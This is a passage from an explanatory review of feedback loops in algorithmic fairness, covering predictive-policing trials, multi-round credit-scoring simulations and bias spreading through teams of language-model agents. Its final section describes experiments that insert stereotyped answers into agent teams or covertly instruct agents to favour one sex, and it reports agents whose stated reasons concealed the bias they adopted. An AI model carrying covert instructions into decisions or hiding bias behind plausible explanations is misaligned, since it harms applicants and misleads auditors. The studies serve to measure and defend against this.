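Arrests in the algorithm's boxes roughly doubled, while total arrests in each division did not change significantly. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, since the boxes also contained more reported crime. But people who live in a targeted box see about twice as many arrests there. In Southwest, the number of Black people arrested inside the boxes rose from 71 to 158, and their share of arrests there rose from 70% to 76%. The sample was too small to tell whether the change in share was due to chance.

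The simulations by Lum and Isaac and by Semsar and colleagues compared where a method sends police with where crime occurs. The trial instead compared who officers arrested when an algorithm directed patrols with who they arrested when human analysts did. If the algorithm and the analysts both sent too many patrols to Latino neighbourhoods, the trial would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the arrests were biased in the first place.

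The design could also hide a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same streets, so both kinds of forecast could draw on the same crime records. If officers recorded extra crimes on an algorithm day, the analyst could use those records the following week. A loop could therefore have grown worse throughout the trial without producing a difference between the two kinds of day. To detect it, researchers would have to assign whole districts to one method for a long time and track where the patrols went.

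The trial also does not refute the Oakland study, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts arrests, or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue. Akpinar and colleagues say some of the researchers behind the trial were affiliated with PredPol.

### When patrols prevent crime

Patrols can also reduce recorded crime if they deter offenders. Jabri studied this in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones that they no longer saw.

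Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, from an average of about 9, with no sign that crime moved to neighbouring boxes. There was weak evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. The patrols also widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. Jabri had data only on the boxes marked for patrol on officers' maps, not on where the officers actually went.

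These results suggest that the same patrol can create two opposite loops. If the patrol deters burglars, police record fewer burglaries in the box, its forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere. Lam's diagrams would show this as a balancing loop. If the patrol stops more drivers, police record more traffic offences in the box, and a system that used those offences would send the patrol back. Which crimes the data include can therefore determine whether a bias grows.

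None of the simulations allows for deterrence, and they differ in their other assumptions.

| Simulation | Effect of patrols on the records | Reporting by victims |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | None at first, then 20% more crime in targeted places | Not modelled separately |
| Urn model | Officers discover crime at its true rate | None, or accurate in both areas |
| Bogotá | None | 13% to 33%, depending on the district |
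| Baltimore | Each officer has a 50% chance of discovering each crime | None, or 40% everywhere |

Oakland's racial disparity comes from the original arrest records, while the added 20% causes its growing concentration. In the urn model, patrols concentrate because the officer learns nothing about the area they don't visit. The Bogotá errors would disappear if every district had the same reporting rate, even a low one, because hot spots depend only on how areas rank. The Baltimore results come from the interaction between the forecasting method, the types of crime and a very high rate of discovery. To predict its own outcome, a department would have to measure how many crimes its patrols discover and prevent, and how reporting varies between neighbourhoods.

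### Police use in 2026

By 2015 almost 60 American cities were using PredPol's software, according to Jabri. Los Angeles stopped in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Other forecasting tools are still in use. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018 without first evaluating their likely long-term effects. The researchers recommend that the city run simulations like theirs before it adopts any more.

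Some agencies now use forecasts to pick out individuals. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted an investigation by the news site 404 Media into units of the US Border Patrol. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers whom they do not suspect of any specific crime. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so a European police force may still use software like PredPol.

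## Credit scoring simulated over time

Unlike a police patrol, which mainly changes what the records contain, a loan changes the borrower's own position, because repaying it raises their credit score and defaulting lowers it. A lending rule can therefore meet a fairness standard when a bank adopts it and still leave a group worse off later. Most research on this problem builds on a model that Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*.

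### One round of lending

The model has two groups, each with its own distribution of credit scores. A person's score determines the probability p that they repay a loan. The bank makes a profit on a repaid loan and a larger loss on a default. The borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default. If the bank refuses the loan, the score doesn't change.

In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assumed that repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. The expected change in a borrower's score is then:

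75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The expected change in a borrower's score is zero when p is two-thirds. A loan raises the score of someone with a 90% chance of repaying by 52.5 points on average, and lowers the score of someone with a 50% chance by 37.5. The model calculates the change in a group's average score by adding up the expected changes for everyone who gets a loan and dividing by the size of the group. Liu and colleagues call a negative result active harm. They call it relative harm if the group does worse than it would have under a profit-maximising bank.

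Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If an applicant repays with probability p, the bank's expected profit is 5p − 4, so it breaks even at 80% and refuses anyone less likely to repay. Each loan it makes then raises the borrower's score on average. Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-maximising bank never causes active harm as long as the bank's loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's.

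Loans to people with a repayment probability between two-thirds and 80% cost the bank money but help the borrowers. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to these people raises their group's average credit score. If the rule makes the bank also lend to people who are much less likely to repay, the group loses that gain.

### Help, no change or harm

The following example uses the same figures. Group A is the disadvantaged group.

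| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Expected score change per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 0% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 32% | 0% | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 30% | 28% | 10% | −82.5 | −2.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank approves 20% of group A and 90% of group B, and group A's average score rises by 10.5 points. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, and equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. The bank chooses the most profitable way to comply, which depends on the relative size of the groups.

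| Group A's share of the population | Group A approved under demographic parity | Change in its average score | Group A approved under equal opportunity | Change in its average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | +12.0 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 20% | 72% | 0 | 72% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −14.9 | 72% | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | −14.9 | 93% | −17.6 |

When group A is large, the bank complies with demographic parity partly by turning away good borrowers in group B. When group A is small, turning those borrowers away would cost the bank more than lending to people in group A who will probably default, so it approves 90% of both groups. Demographic parity is therefore more likely to harm the group it is meant to protect when that group is a small minority.

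Demographic parity does more damage than equal opportunity when group A is 10% of the population, but less when it is 5%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that neither rule is better in general. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If nearly all of that group's reliable borrowers have high scores, a profit-maximising bank may already approve a larger share of them than of the other group's reliable borrowers. The bank can then equalise the two shares by lending less to the disadvantaged group.

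Fairness rules look better if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays. Someone to whom the bank assigns a 60% chance of repaying may have a 75% chance, and a loan would raise their score by about 19 points on average. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping both rules and maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would approve only the top 40% of group A. This approach only works if the bank can predict accurately how a loan affects a borrower.

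### The simulation with American credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, who made up 18% and 82% of the simulated population.

When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average credit score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects to each other, and neither lowered the score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered it. At that ratio, the bank breaks even only at a repayment probability of 91%, so lending to people likely to default becomes a much more expensive way to achieve parity.

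The scores are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The repayment data record whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months, which may differ from whether they would repay a new loan. The model also measures a borrower's welfare only by their credit score, so it leaves out the benefit of whatever they bought with the money, such as a car that let them take a better job.

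### From one round to many

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the model to many rounds, in which borrowers can apply again with their new scores. Srinivasan (2020), a member of the team, describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym*. In a simulation of 100 rounds, an equal opportunity bank gave the disadvantaged group many more loans than a profit-maximising bank did. The equal opportunity bank also lent to more people who defaulted, so the gap between the groups' credit scores widened.

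This weakens the earlier finding that the two policies affect the disadvantaged group about equally. But the Google team built its own simulator, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason for the difference. Srinivasan points out that the result also depends on what counts as a benefit. The disadvantaged group does better under equal opportunity if the measure is access to loans, but worse if it is the credit score.

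The simulations also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round without satisfying it overall. This happens when one group applies more in the strict rounds and the other in the generous ones, as in the earlier example of a bank's monthly approval figures.

People can also change their behaviour in response to a rule. According to a 2020 study quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, a favourable decision can give someone a "leg-up" that improves their prospects, or it can reduce their motivation to improve. A fairness rule narrows the disparity if the first effect is stronger and can widen it if the second is. Lam's loop diagrams of affirmative action also depend on which effect is stronger.

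Some people may stop applying. In a model by Tatsunori Hashimoto and three co-authors, users leave a service more often when it makes mistakes about them. Suppose a system makes errors for 5% of 900 majority users and 30% of 100 minority users, an overall error rate of 7.5%. If half the minority users leave, the rate falls to 6.3%, and the system appears to have improved. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates a similar process in lending and finds trade-offs between accuracy, keeping applicants and long-term fairness that don't appear in a single round.

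### Causal graphs for a changing system

In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) redraw the lending model as a causal graph. Group membership influences a person's score and chance of repaying, the bank's decision depends on the score and possibly the group, and the decision and repayment together determine the next score. To represent many rounds, they repeat the graph, starting each round with the score from the last. An equation describes each arrow's effect, so a researcher can replace one equation, keep the others fixed and see what changes.

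They used this to add a credit bureau, which the original model left out. In their experiment, the bureau raises every score below 600 to 600. The change applies regardless of race and makes it easier for Black applicants to get loans. But if the bank's cut-off for them is below 600, their average score gets worse because the bank now lends to people who look reliable but are likely to default. The effect was stronger under demographic parity than under equal opportunity.

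Creager and colleagues then tested how much errors in the model matter over several rounds. In one version, the bank set its cut-offs as if people with the same score were equally likely to repay regardless of race, which is not true in the data. In another, the simulated borrowers repaid at those incorrect rates. Both errors had little effect on the bank's profit but more effect on how the groups' scores changed, especially the second error. A bank that checks its forecasts only against its profits could therefore miss errors that matter to its customers.

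A real bank also doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Creager and colleagues addressed this with a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines a statistical prediction of how each loan would turn out with weights that correct for the bank's past choices. If the bank approved only one in ten applicants with a certain score, for example, each of those loans counts ten times. The estimator was more accurate than prediction alone, especially for policies that lend to people with low scores. But the weighting works for such policies only if the bank has already made some loans to these people. The researchers tested the estimator only on simulated records.

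### FairSense

Each of these studies explored a few scenarios. FairSense, a tool by She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), explores hundreds and ranks the factors that influence the results. It works in four steps.

1. The developer describes the system, meaning a predictive model and a rule that turns its predictions into decisions. The developer also describes the environment: the population, how decisions change it, and who applies next. Each design choice or uncertain fact becomes a parameter with several possible values.
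2. The program takes one combination of values, called a configuration, and simulates the system round by round. Because the changes are partly random, it runs many possible histories, until it has estimated the average result to within about 5%.
3. It measures how much unfairness grew in each history, using either the average or the worst level and subtracting the level in the first round. If the gap in approval rates is 4, 5, 9 and 6 percentage points in four rounds, the average increase is 2 points and the maximum increase is 5.
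4. It fits a regression to the results from all configurations and calculates how much of the variation each parameter explains, alone and in combination with each other parameter.

The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of parameters, so FairSense can run a sample that includes every pair of parameter values at least once. With ten yes-or-no parameters, this takes 12 configurations instead of 1,024.

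In the lending case, She and colleagues used the same American credit data and varied five parameters. The bank either maximised profit or followed equal opportunity, and its losses on defaults had eight settings. Repayment added between 8 and 20 points to a score, default took away between 16 and 40, and the way scores shifted had three settings. This gave 768 configurations and 6,844 simulated histories. The gap in approval rates grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points between the first and last rounds, and by 10 points or more in about 17% of configurations. The table shows what explained the variation in the maximum increase.

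| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Lending rule | 76.5% |
| Bank's losses on defaults | 8.7% |
| Lending rule combined with bank's losses | 8.7% |
| Lending rule combined with score penalty for default | 1.4% |
| Score penalty for default | 1.4% |

The ten remaining terms each explained less than 1% of the variation. Testing a sample of 135 configurations took 24 minutes and produced nearly the same ranking as testing all 768, which took 2.3 hours. She and her colleagues also applied FairSense to predictive policing and opioid risk scores. For the opioid scores, the choice of predictive model explained 97% of the variation.

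The gap grew less under profit maximisation than under equal opportunity, and She and colleagues conclude that profit maximisation is fairer in the long run. Their measure doesn't establish that, because it subtracts the initial gap. If a profit-maximising bank's gap grows from 30 points to 31 and an equal opportunity bank's grows from 10 to 15, the profit-maximising bank scores better on their measure, although its gap is much larger throughout. A developer choosing between the two rules would also need to see the size of the gap.

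### When a fairer rule also benefits the bank

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo returned to a single round of lending. A fairer rule usually costs the bank money at first, but they asked whether it could leave both the bank and the applicants better off once borrowers' scores have changed.

A bank can increase its future profit by lending to applicants on whom it just breaks even. Suppose it earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of five-sixths. If a borrower at that level repays, their chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 90%, and the bank can expect a profit of 0.4 on it. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth about 0.33 in expected future profit (five-sixths of 0.4), which the bank gives up if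 it refuses the applicant.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same credit data, varying the weight given to fairness relative to the bank's losses. Their first fairness measure was the rejection rate of the worse-off group. When repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight was at least as good for both the bank and the applicants and better for one of them. At 0.19, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When repayment added 150 points instead of 75, every weight below about 0.27 was a poor choice.

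Measuring fairness by the gap between the groups' rejection rates gave a different result. A bank can narrow that gap by refusing more white applicants, but this reduces its future profit from the larger group. Under this measure, the bank's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

A bank can also appear to benefit when its customers are worse off. In one test, scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. Lending more to Black applicants made them less likely to repay future loans but improved the accuracy of the bank's later decisions, because more of the people it refused would have defaulted. Accuracy is therefore a bad measure of whether a lending rule has helped anyone.

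### How much depends on the assumptions

These studies used real scores and repayment rates but assumed how lending would change them. None followed real borrowers after a bank changed its rule. Yining She and colleagues argue that FairSense doesn't need an accurate model of the environment, because its purpose is to find which uncertainties matter. In their lending case, the size of the score changes had little effect on the gap in approval rates, so a developer could reasonably spend more time on choosing the lending rule.

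That is a good answer for the factors the developer thought to vary, within the ranges tested. The ranges affect the ranking. If a factor has a linear effect, doubling the range over which it is tested quadruples the variance it contributes. The lending analysis also didn't vary the chance that people with a given score repay, although Creager and colleagues had found that group outcomes were especially sensitive to it. And no sensitivity analysis can reveal the effect of anything the model omits, such as a rival bank or a recession.

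A factor that matters little for one outcome can also be decisive for another. With the score changes tested in FairSense, the repayment probability above which a loan helps the borrower's score ranged from 44% to 83%, compared with 67% in the original model. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed in their main tests that a refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. With that penalty, a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, an applicant with a 44% chance of repaying would do as well with a loan as without one. Liu and colleagues had assumed no penalty, arguing that a refused application lowers a real score only slightly compared with a default. If Liu and colleagues are right, many of the extra loans that look helpful in Valdrighi and colleagues' model would do harm.

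She and colleagues did not validate their simulations against real outcomes and say they know of no data that would allow it. Testing every configuration on real people would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they point out that their conclusions agree with earlier models, including that of Liu and colleagues. This agreement is weak support, since their lending case uses the same credit data and takes much of its design from those models. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024), which studies how measures such as subsidies could move a population towards a fair state, also relies on partly simulated data.

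A lender could check some of the model's assumptions without an experiment. Applicants just above its cut-off are probably similar to those just below, so comparing the two groups' credit scores two years later would show roughly how a loan affects borrowers near the cut-off. The lender would learn little about people with much lower scores, to whom a fairness rule might extend credit. Researchers also suggest continuing to compare the model with new data once a system is in use, and correcting the model when it no longer matches the data.

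## Teams of language-model agents that decide together

The lending simulations trace how one decision changes the next over months or years. A team of AI agents can have a feedback loop inside a single decision. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out a task. Developers have built teams of these agents to screen résumés, suggest diagnoses and trade shares. The agents read one another's answers and revise their own, so the others may correct a biased agent or copy it.

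### A team as a graph

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a team with a communication graph, a schedule and an aggregation rule. An arrow in the graph means one agent receives another's answers. The schedule lists which agents answer in each round, and the aggregation rule turns their answers into a final decision, for example by majority vote. In a hiring team, a résumé screener might send its answer to an HR assistant and a hiring manager, who then exchange answers until the manager decides. The schedule matters because the manager may decide differently if it answers before hearing from the assistant.

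The researchers compared five arrangements of five agents.

| Arrangement | Whose answers an agent sees | Order | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All four others | All answer at once, three times | Majority vote |
| Mesh | Three others | All answer at once, three times | Majority vote |
| Star | The centre sees all four others, who see only the centre | Centre, then the others, then centre again | Centre's second answer |
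| Chain | The previous agent | One at a time | Fifth agent's answer |
| Cycle | The previous agent | As in the chain, then the first agent again | First agent's second answer |

Each team predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years, or whether a diabetes patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Each task used 1,000 records, with 250 men and 250 women for each outcome. Men and women therefore had equal base rates, which removes the conflict between fairness measures that made the COMPAS dispute hard to settle.

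All the agents in a team used the same model, saw the whole record and answered yes or no with a short reason. The researchers tested five models with roughly 8 to 35 billion parameters, and tested one of them, Qwen3-8B, again in a mode where it reasons at length before answering.

### Inserting biased answers

The researchers ran each team normally, then ran it again with some of the agents' answers replaced by "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, whatever their record, with a crude stereotype as the reason. They never replaced an answer in the final round. As in the tests of software components, comparing the two runs shows the effect of one change. Other researchers instruct an agent to be biased, but they don't control what it tells the rest of the team.

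Decision divergence is the share of records for which an agent's answer differs between the two runs:

D = (1/N) × Σ δ(rᵢ, r̃ᵢ)

Here N is the number of records, rᵢ is the agent's normal answer for record i, and r̃ᵢ is its answer after the insertion. The function δ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

Bias adoption measures whether the changes follow the inserted answer, bᵢ. It is the share of records on which the agent moved to the inserted answer, minus the share on which it moved away:

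D⁺ = (1/N) × Σ δ(rᵢ, bᵢ) × [1 − δ(r̃ᵢ, bᵢ)]

D⁻ = (1/N) × Σ [1 − δ(rᵢ, bᵢ)] × δ(r̃ᵢ, bᵢ)

Bias adoption = D⁺ − D⁻

Suppose an agent judges 50 men and 50 women. After the insertion, it changes its answer from yes to no for 12 women and from no to yes for 8 men, so 20 answers move towards the bias. Another 5 answers move away from it. Since 25 of the 100 answers changed, the agent's decision divergence is 0.25, and its bias adoption is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If 12 answers had moved towards the bias and 13 away from it, divergence would still be 0.25 but adoption would be −0.01.

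For a whole team, the researchers average these figures over the agents the insertion could have reached. They measure changes in the final decision separately because the outcome of a vote can stay the same even when some agents change their answers. In one mesh test, agents changed 10% of their answers but the team changed only 5% of its decisions.

### Chains, stars and denser teams

The main fairness measure was the equal opportunity gap, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates. Inserting biased answers raised it by up to 0.70 in chains and 0.61 in cycles. For example, a team that had said yes to 80% of qualifying men and 80% of qualifying women might, after a rise of 0.70, say yes to 95% of the men and 25% of the women. The largest rise in a fully connected team was 0.25, after the researchers replaced four of the five first answers. Mesh teams changed even less.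 The largest rises in chain, cycle and fully connected teams all came from Qwen3-8B. With several other models, the gap barely changed in most tests.

In the star network, the central agent had more influence than the outer agents. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' answers and 22% of its own final answers. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect, and replacing all four changed about 13.5% of the final decisions.

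An agent in a chain sees only one other agent's answer, so if that answer is replaced, the agent sees nothing else from the team. In a fully connected team with one replaced answer, each agent that receives it also sees three ordinary answers and has its own earlier one. The arrangements also reach a final decision differently, so the experiment can't separate the protection provided by the extra connections from that provided by voting or by answering independently first.

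Replacing an answer near the end of a chain generally had a larger effect. For one model, Gemma-4-26B, average divergence rose from 0.17 when the researchers replaced the first agent's answer to 0.30 when they replaced the fourth's. Part of this increase comes from the averaging, because the first figure covers four later agents, most of them several steps away, while the second covers only the agent immediately after the replacement.

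Distance didn't always weaken the effect. In the cycle, replacing the fifth agent's answer changed about 14% of the first agent's final decisions, but replacing the fourth agent's changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the model can recognise a crude stereotype when it reads one directly, but not after another agent has rephrased it.

The agents' stated reasons fit that idea. The researchers read about a hundred explanations from Qwen3-8B in the income task, all from cases where an agent had changed a correct answer in the direction of the bias. For women, agents dismissed education or investment gains that they had previously accepted as evidence of a high income. For men, they accepted evidence they had previously found too weak. Some agents explicitly rejected judging by gender but reversed their answers anyway. An auditor who read only the explanations could easily have missed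 the bias.

### Changed decisions behind a stable gap

In one chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, the insertion reversed up to 20% of the final decisions while the equal opportunity gap barely changed. The table shows how this can happen. Suppose the team originally recognises 200 of the 250 high-earning men and 175 of the 250 high-earning women, and then 200 of its 1,000 decisions change.

| Decisions that change | High-earning men recognised | High-earning women recognised | Gap |
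|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 100 men and 100 women who earn less | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 50 high earners of each sex from yes to no, and 50 from no to yes | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 100 high earners of each sex from yes to no | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 25 high-earning men from yes to no, 25 high-earning women from no to yes, and 150 people who earn less | 70% | 80% | 10 points, reversed |

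The gap stays the same in the second row because equal opportunity excludes everyone whose correct answer is no, half the sample. In the next two rows, the changes cancel out within each sex or affect both sexes equally. The last row would also count as no change because, although Chataigner and colleagues describe the gap as signed, their appendix defines it as the higher rate minus the lower one, whichever sex that favours.

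If all 200 changes had followed the inserted bias, men would have gained and women would have lost. That would have changed the gap unless every change affected people who earn less.

### Four patterns of response

Divergence and adoption together separate four kinds of behaviour.

| Pattern | Decision divergence | Bias adoption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | Low | Near zero | Gemma-4-26B in fully connected and mesh teams |
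| Sensitive but undirected | High | Near zero | Gemma-4-12B in chains and cycles |
| Bias-adopting | High | Clearly positive | Qwen3-8B |
| Bias-counteracting | High | Clearly negative | Gemma-4-26B in chains and cycles |

Gemma-4-26B appears twice, so the pattern depends on the arrangement as well as the model. A counteracting team can still be unfair if it overcorrects and favours the other sex.

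Language models also generate text partly at random, so two ordinary runs can differ. This variation was negligible for Qwen3-8B in its normal mode and the two Gemma models, but large for others, reaching 39% on the hospital task. Only divergence above that level can count as an effect of the insertion.

An unexpected answer might disturb a team whether or not the answer is biased. To test this with Qwen3-8B, the researchers inserted roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, assigned without regard to gender, with reasons based on education, criminal history or medical history. Divergence was often higher than with the biased answers, but adoption of the gender bias stayed close to zero, so only the biased answers pushed this model towards the bias. It is unclear whether the agents copied the random answers, because the researchers measured adoption only against the biased ones.

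### Favor Bias Strength

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked whether the combined bias of several agents exceeds the sum of their individual biases. Their agents predicted which students would fail a mathematics or Portuguese course. The researchers covertly instructed some agents to favour one sex and compared the results with those of a run without that instruction.

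Their measure, Favor Bias Strength (FBS), uses the share of each group that the system predicts will fail:

FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_d − b_d)

Here b is the rate in the normal run, r is the rate in the biased run, f is the favoured group and d is the other group. If the predicted failure rate falls from 30% to 22% for women and rises from 30% to 33% for men, FBS is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 in favour of women. This sum equals the change in the demographic parity difference, so decisions that cancel out within a group do not affect it either. FBS has the advantage of separating help for one group from harm to the other.

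In the largest of the three pipelines, one agent summarises patterns in the data, and another agent and a conventional statistical model each predict the results. When the two predictions disagree, a judge agent makes the final decision. The table gives the mathematics results when the instruction favoured women.

| Model | Explainer biased | Predictor biased | Judge biased | Sum of the three | All three biased together |
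|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that teams amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts, and say that similar patterns appear across models. In this table, the combined effect exceeds the sum for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 but not for the other three models. A rough calculation that treats the published margins of error as independent suggests that only Gemini 3's excess is too large to be chance. For the Portuguese course, the combined effect exceeded the sum for three models, but by less than 0.06. In the smaller pipeline with only an explainer and a predictor, Wu and colleagues describe the combined effect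 as less than the sum.

The Gemini 3 result is still plausible because of how the pipeline works. Suppose the statistical model predicts that 100 women will fail. A normal predictor predicts a pass for 5 of them, and a biased one for 30. A fair judge accepts one in five of these changes, and a biased judge accepts them all. The number of women moved to a pass is then 1 if both agents are fair, 6 if only the predictor is biased, 5 if only the judge is biased, and 30 if both are. The statistical model is a useful check as long as the judge is fair. Adding it and the judge cut the average effect of a biased predictor by 74%.

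### Bias that nobody inserted

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) combined three different models in each team and inserted nothing. The teams predicted people's income or credit risk by discussing each case until they agreed. The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women for three of the income teams, under two ways of organising the discussion.

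| Team | Each model alone | Team, first method | Team, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first team was less fair than any of its members and the second was fairer than all of them. Across all the simulations, the median change in this measure was a 3% reduction for income and an 8% reduction for credit. But at the 95th percentile, the gap grew by 38% for income and 45% for credit, and some other measures increased far more. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a company can't infer a team's bias from tests of its individual members.

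That advice is sound, but the extreme figures are less alarming than they look. The income test used 488 people, so an accuracy gap has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, which is larger than the first team's increase. Testing the same people each time reduces the error in a comparison but doesn't remove it. The researchers also compared each team with each of its members separately, so the same team could count as both an increase and a reduction. By the second method, the third team's gap was 24% larger than Claude's and 37% smaller than Grok's. Percentages can also exaggerate a small absolute change when the original gap is tiny.

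In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) correct a related mistake in their first draft. They had compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and took a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so most of that ratio would appear without any bias. They had also predicted that disparities would grow as a system added steps such as deliberation, but they didn't find this pattern. This is weak evidence about real teams, because their "panel" was one model playing several parts in a single reply.

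Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, found that bias grew more steadily. In each of 70 scenarios, such as a choice between visa applicants, their agents gave three people probabilities of being chosen. As the answers passed along a chain of agents, the probabilities became more concentrated on one person. For example, the first agent might give the three people 60%, 20% and 20%, and a later agent might give them 70%, 20% and 10%. This happened even when the agents had different professions or roles.

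Concentration alone doesn't show group bias, since agents could become more certain about people chosen at random. But in one four-agent chain, the final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. The instructions told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so this is weak evidence about systems whose agents are told only to choose the best candidate.

Interaction can also reduce bias. In negotiations described in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents aligned with an ethical framework partly moderated the demographic bias of hostile partners.

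### When more connections make bias worse

Chataigner and colleagues found that dense connections limited the spread of an inserted bias, but two other studies found that dense connections made bias worse. Li and colleagues often saw the strongest concentration in fully connected teams. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, gave five agents questions that invite stereotypes and counted the discussions that ended with no agent giving a stereotyped answer. With one model, Llama 3.1 70B, 84% of discussions ended this way when the agents were connected in a chain, and 71% when they were fully connected.

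The studies tested different things. A well-connected team can outvote a replaced answer because it is an outlier. But no agent opposes a bias that they all already share, and with more connections, each agent encounters it more often. Nguyen and colleagues also told their agents to represent particular social groups, including the groups that the questions were about.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains the growth of a shared bias with a model from the physics of magnets. Let m be the average of the agents' answers, from −1 if all choose one option to +1 if all choose the other. In simplified form, the average in the next round is:

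m′ = tanh(Km + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and b is the agents' own leaning. K is how strongly the agents tend to conform, multiplied by the number of answers each one sees and divided by the randomness of their replies. If b is 0.1, about 55% of agents would choose the favoured option if they ignored one another. With the same b, the share settles at about 60% when K is 0.5 and at 98% when K is 2. In a large team, the behaviour changes sharply as K passes 1, but in a team of five or ten it changes more gradually.

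The experiments broadly matched the model. When the replies had little randomness, the teams reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. But in a gender task, the fitted conformity was negative for the GPT models, which suggests those agents tended to move away from the majority. If so, an extra connection between agents would weaken a shared leaning.

Okawa also found that mixing different models weakened the consensus. Li and colleagues found that concentration relative to the first agent reached 2.04 for a team of GPT-4o-mini agents, 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 agents and 1.44 for a mixture. A mixed team can therefore do better than a team of its worst model but worse than a team of its best.

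### From test teams to deployed ones

Chataigner and colleagues tested chains of five copies of one model, all doing the same job with the same information. Their results can't show whether a deployed chain with more varied agents would be more or less vulnerable. In such a chain, one agent might extract facts from a résumé, another evaluate them and a third write a summary. If the first leaves out a woman's management experience, the others can't restore it, which could make the chain more vulnerable. But agents with different tasks or models may not repeat one another's mistakes, which could make it less vulnerable.

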